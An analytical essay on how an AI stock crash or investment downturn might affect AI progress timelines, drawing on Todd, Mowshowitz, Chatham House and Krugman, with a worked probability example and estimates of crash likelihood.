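Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and careers, warned in *AI stocks could crash* (2024) that a crash could reduce investment and modestly lengthen AI timelines. He thought a 50 per cent fall in AI shares might add a couple of years to estimates of when AI will transform the economy.

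A reader commenting on Todd's post argued that AI is unusually exposed to a downturn because its progress comes from exponential growth in compute and methods, which depends on exponential growth in money and in people joining the field. The reader contrasted this with the iPhone. Apple held more than $250 billion in cash in 2017 and had no good way to invest it, so a loss of outside capital would hardly have slowed the company.

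Todd agreed that a large and lasting fall in investment would slow AI a lot. But share prices can crash without investment falling much, and past spending has already ensured a good deal of compute growth, so the effects of a cut might appear only after a couple of years. New advances might have revived investment by then. The reader accepted this and now expected lower investment and weaker results to reinforce each other less. Todd also admitted that this argument had become weaker since the original post, because spending now relied more on debt and took up a larger share of revenue.

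The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz expects even less effect, arguing in *Bubble, Bubble, Toil and Trouble* (2025) that a fall in prices would presumably slow progress slightly but would not ultimately matter much. Mowshowitz argued that such a fall would usually not reflect a change in what AI can do, but allowed that it would be justified if it followed bad news about future abilities.

The 2022 downturn supports this view. Nvidia's shares fell about 60 per cent, and the wider technology market had its worst year since 2008, yet OpenAI trained GPT-4 that summer and released ChatGPT in November. Capital spending by the four largest technology companies stopped growing in 2023 but held at about $150 billion. AI was then a small part of that spending, though, and the companies could pay for it out of profits, whereas a similar fall in 2027 would hit a boom that needs outside money.

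Mowshowitz and the reader were partly answering different questions, one about share prices and the other about investment. A fall in share prices that lasts a few months would probably cause no measurable delay. If spending halved for three years, the delay would be closer to two years, and Todd's estimate looks about right for that case.

AI progress can also slow for reasons other than a lack of compute. The International AI Safety Report for 2026, by Bengio and colleagues, considers a slowdown, steady progress and a sharp acceleration all plausible before 2030, and lists shortages of data or energy as possible causes of a slowdown. If a data shortage coincided with a funding bust, the bust would look more harmful than it was, since progress would have slowed anyway.

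### Cheap chips, government money and China

After a crash, wealthy companies or investors could buy compute at a small fraction of its original price and perhaps even speed up their research, according to Transformer's *What happens when the AI bubble bursts?*. Skilled people would also be easier to hire, as they were after the dot-com crash.

If renting a chip cost $2 an hour before a crash and 50 cents afterwards, a $10 million grant would buy 20 million chip-hours instead of 5 million. That is enough for about seven training runs the size of DeepSeek's V3, up from fewer than two. A university group with an unfashionable idea could then test it at a large scale, which neural network researchers could not do in the 1990s.

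Data centres left over from an AI bust would not stay useful for long. The historian of technology Andrew Odlyzko told Transformer that the British railway mania of the 1840s ruined investors but left the country with an excellent network. Railways stayed useful for decades, while AI data centres may have a working life of only three to five years. Their chips are also poor at general computing, and many of the buildings are far from users.

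Chips will also become cheap only if demand for them falls, and a fall in share prices alone will not cause that. Mowshowitz pointed out in 2025 that the price of renting older chips was rising, and in November 2026 the companies renting them out still had waiting lists. As long as that continues, a crash would make shares in chip companies cheap but would do little to make the chips themselves cheaper or easier to get.

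Governments could replace some of the lost money. Chatham House's *How an AI bubble bursting could erode US tech dominance* (2025) suggests that struggling American companies would shift from consumers to defence contracts. In the summer of 2025, the Pentagon gave Google, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Even the full $200 million is less than half of 1 per cent of the cash OpenAI expects to use in 2026. Contracts would have to be a hundred times larger to keep a frontier laboratory going, and Congress would probably approve that only if it saw AI as a matter of national survival.

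Chatham House also argues that China would be better placed to survive a crash. Its AI industry draws on state investment and subsidies as well as private capital, and favours smaller, cheaper models that anyone can adopt. If American companies retreated to expensive products and government work, Chinese models could become the standard in much of the developing world.

This is a reasonable forecast about market share, but it implies much less about how soon AI gains new abilities. Less American spending would slow the Chinese laboratories that learn from American models, and export rules would still keep them from buying the chips a crash made cheap. Chatham House based its scenario partly on the belief that language models were reaching a plateau, but the models kept improving in 2026.

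### A downturn as cause and as signal

A downturn can delay AI by reducing the compute available. It can also be a sign that AI was already progressing more slowly than people had hoped, and then forecasts should move later even if the lost funding itself slowed nothing. The two effects are easy to confuse, but a small example can show the difference.

Suppose there are two equally likely worlds, one in which AI is progressing fast and one in which it is progressing slowly. A downturn has a probability of 0.2 in the fast world and 0.4 in the slow one, where disappointed investors are more likely to leave. Without a downturn, AI reaches some milestone by a given date with probability 0.8 in the fast world and 0.2 in the slow one. A downturn halves both figures. It is easiest to count 100 cases:

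1. Fifty cases are fast and 50 are slow. A downturn happens in 10 of the fast cases and 20 of the slow ones, so in 30 altogether.
2. In the 70 cases without a downturn, AI reaches the milestone in 32 fast ones (40 × 0.8) and 6 slow ones (30 × 0.2). That is 38 out of 70, or 0.54.
3. In the 30 cases with a downturn, it does so in 4 fast ones (10 × 0.4) and 2 slow ones (20 × 0.1). That is 6 out of 30, or 0.20.
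4. Overall, it reaches the milestone in 44 cases out of 100, or 0.44.

If a downturn did no harm, AI would reach the milestone in 8 of the 10 fast cases with a downturn and 4 of the 20 slow ones, which is 12 of 30, or 0.40. News of a downturn would still lower the forecast from 0.54 to 0.40, only because two-thirds of downturns happen in the slow world. The lost money accounts for the further drop from 0.40 to 0.20.

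The results depend on the inputs:

| What changes | No downturn | Downturn | Downturn that does no harm | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the original example) | 0.54 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| A downturn lowers the chances by a quarter, not a half | 0.54 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| A downturn is equally likely (0.3) in both worlds | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| Downturn probability is 0.1 if fast, 0.5 if slow | 0.59 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.46 |
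| Downturn probability is 0.4 if fast, 0.2 if slow | 0.46 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| The fast world has a probability of 0.8 | 0.71 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.61 |

The "Overall" column includes the harm from a downturn in every row.

The fall of 5 November 2026 probably resembles the third case, because voters' dislike of data centres is weak evidence of whether AI research is going well. It may even resemble the fifth, because faster progress leads to more construction and more worry about AI, and so to a stronger political reaction. In either case, a forecaster should account for the likely loss of compute but should not also conclude that AI is slowing down.

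OpenAI's flat revenue is more informative, but it is also ambiguous. Revenue stalled partly because customers disliked GPT-6.2, while Google's newest model was gaining users and Anthropic was doing well with businesses. Revenue lost to competitors is a bad sign for OpenAI but weak evidence about AI as a whole. If customers can easily switch between models, as Eisman worries, profits could also disappoint while abilities keep improving.

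A forecaster learns even less from share prices after the laboratories have published their results. Someone who knows that agents' time horizons doubled roughly every four months through 2026 already has strong evidence about which world this is, and should move the two downturn probabilities closer together. In *The chips are down*, the economist Paul Krugman recalled Paul Samuelson's old joke that the stock market had predicted nine of the last five recessions. Krugman counted two false alarms within about a year and a half, when the market fell sharply over tariffs in April 2025 and over the war with Iran.

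An investment downturn would cut the chances of reaching a milestone expected in 2027 by less than half, because laboratories have already ordered most of the chips they will use by then. A cut of half is more plausible for a milestone expected in the early 2030s.

### How likely is a crash?

Published probabilities are for different events, and few are directly about investment. Mowshowitz gave about a 25 per cent chance that the Nasdaq would fall 20 per cent and stay down for six months "within the next few years". The whole American market has had falls like that about five times in 50 years. At one chance in ten each year, the probability over three years is 1 − 0.9³, or 27 per cent, so Mowshowitz's estimate for the Nasdaq is roughly the ordinary risk for the whole market. That may be too low in a boom this large.

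By that definition the autumn 2026 fall was not yet a crash. On 5 November the Nasdaq was 12 per cent below its record, and a 20 per cent fall would have taken it to about 22,100.

Todd estimated in 2024 that Nvidia's shares had about a 15 per cent chance of more than halving within a year. The estimate came from option prices, which reflect how much traders expect a share to move and which implied an annual volatility of 60 per cent. A halving is a change of −0.69 on a logarithmic scale, or 1.16 times that volatility, and a bell curve centred on no change gives a 12 per cent chance of a fall at least that large. Option pricing also allows for the fact that volatility lowers a share's typical growth, which raises the chance to between 15 and 20 per cent. If the chance were 15 per cent every year, the chance of at least one such fall in three years would be 39 per cent.

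Surveys measure how many people are worried, not how likely a crash is. *Is the AI industry in a bubble* reports that in October 2025, 54 per cent of fund managers said AI shares were in a bubble and 38 per cent said they were not. Many of those who saw a bubble presumably still held the shares.

A forecaster needs the probability that spending on compute will fall, which is lower than the probability that AI shares will fall. If there is a 35 per cent chance of a serious fall in AI shares by the end of 2029, and half of such falls lead to a real cut in capital spending, the chance of a cut by that route is about 18 per cent. Half may be too low, because spending depends so heavily on debt. Political limits on construction or a shortage of power could also add a few points. An overall chance of 20 to 30 per cent seems reasonable.
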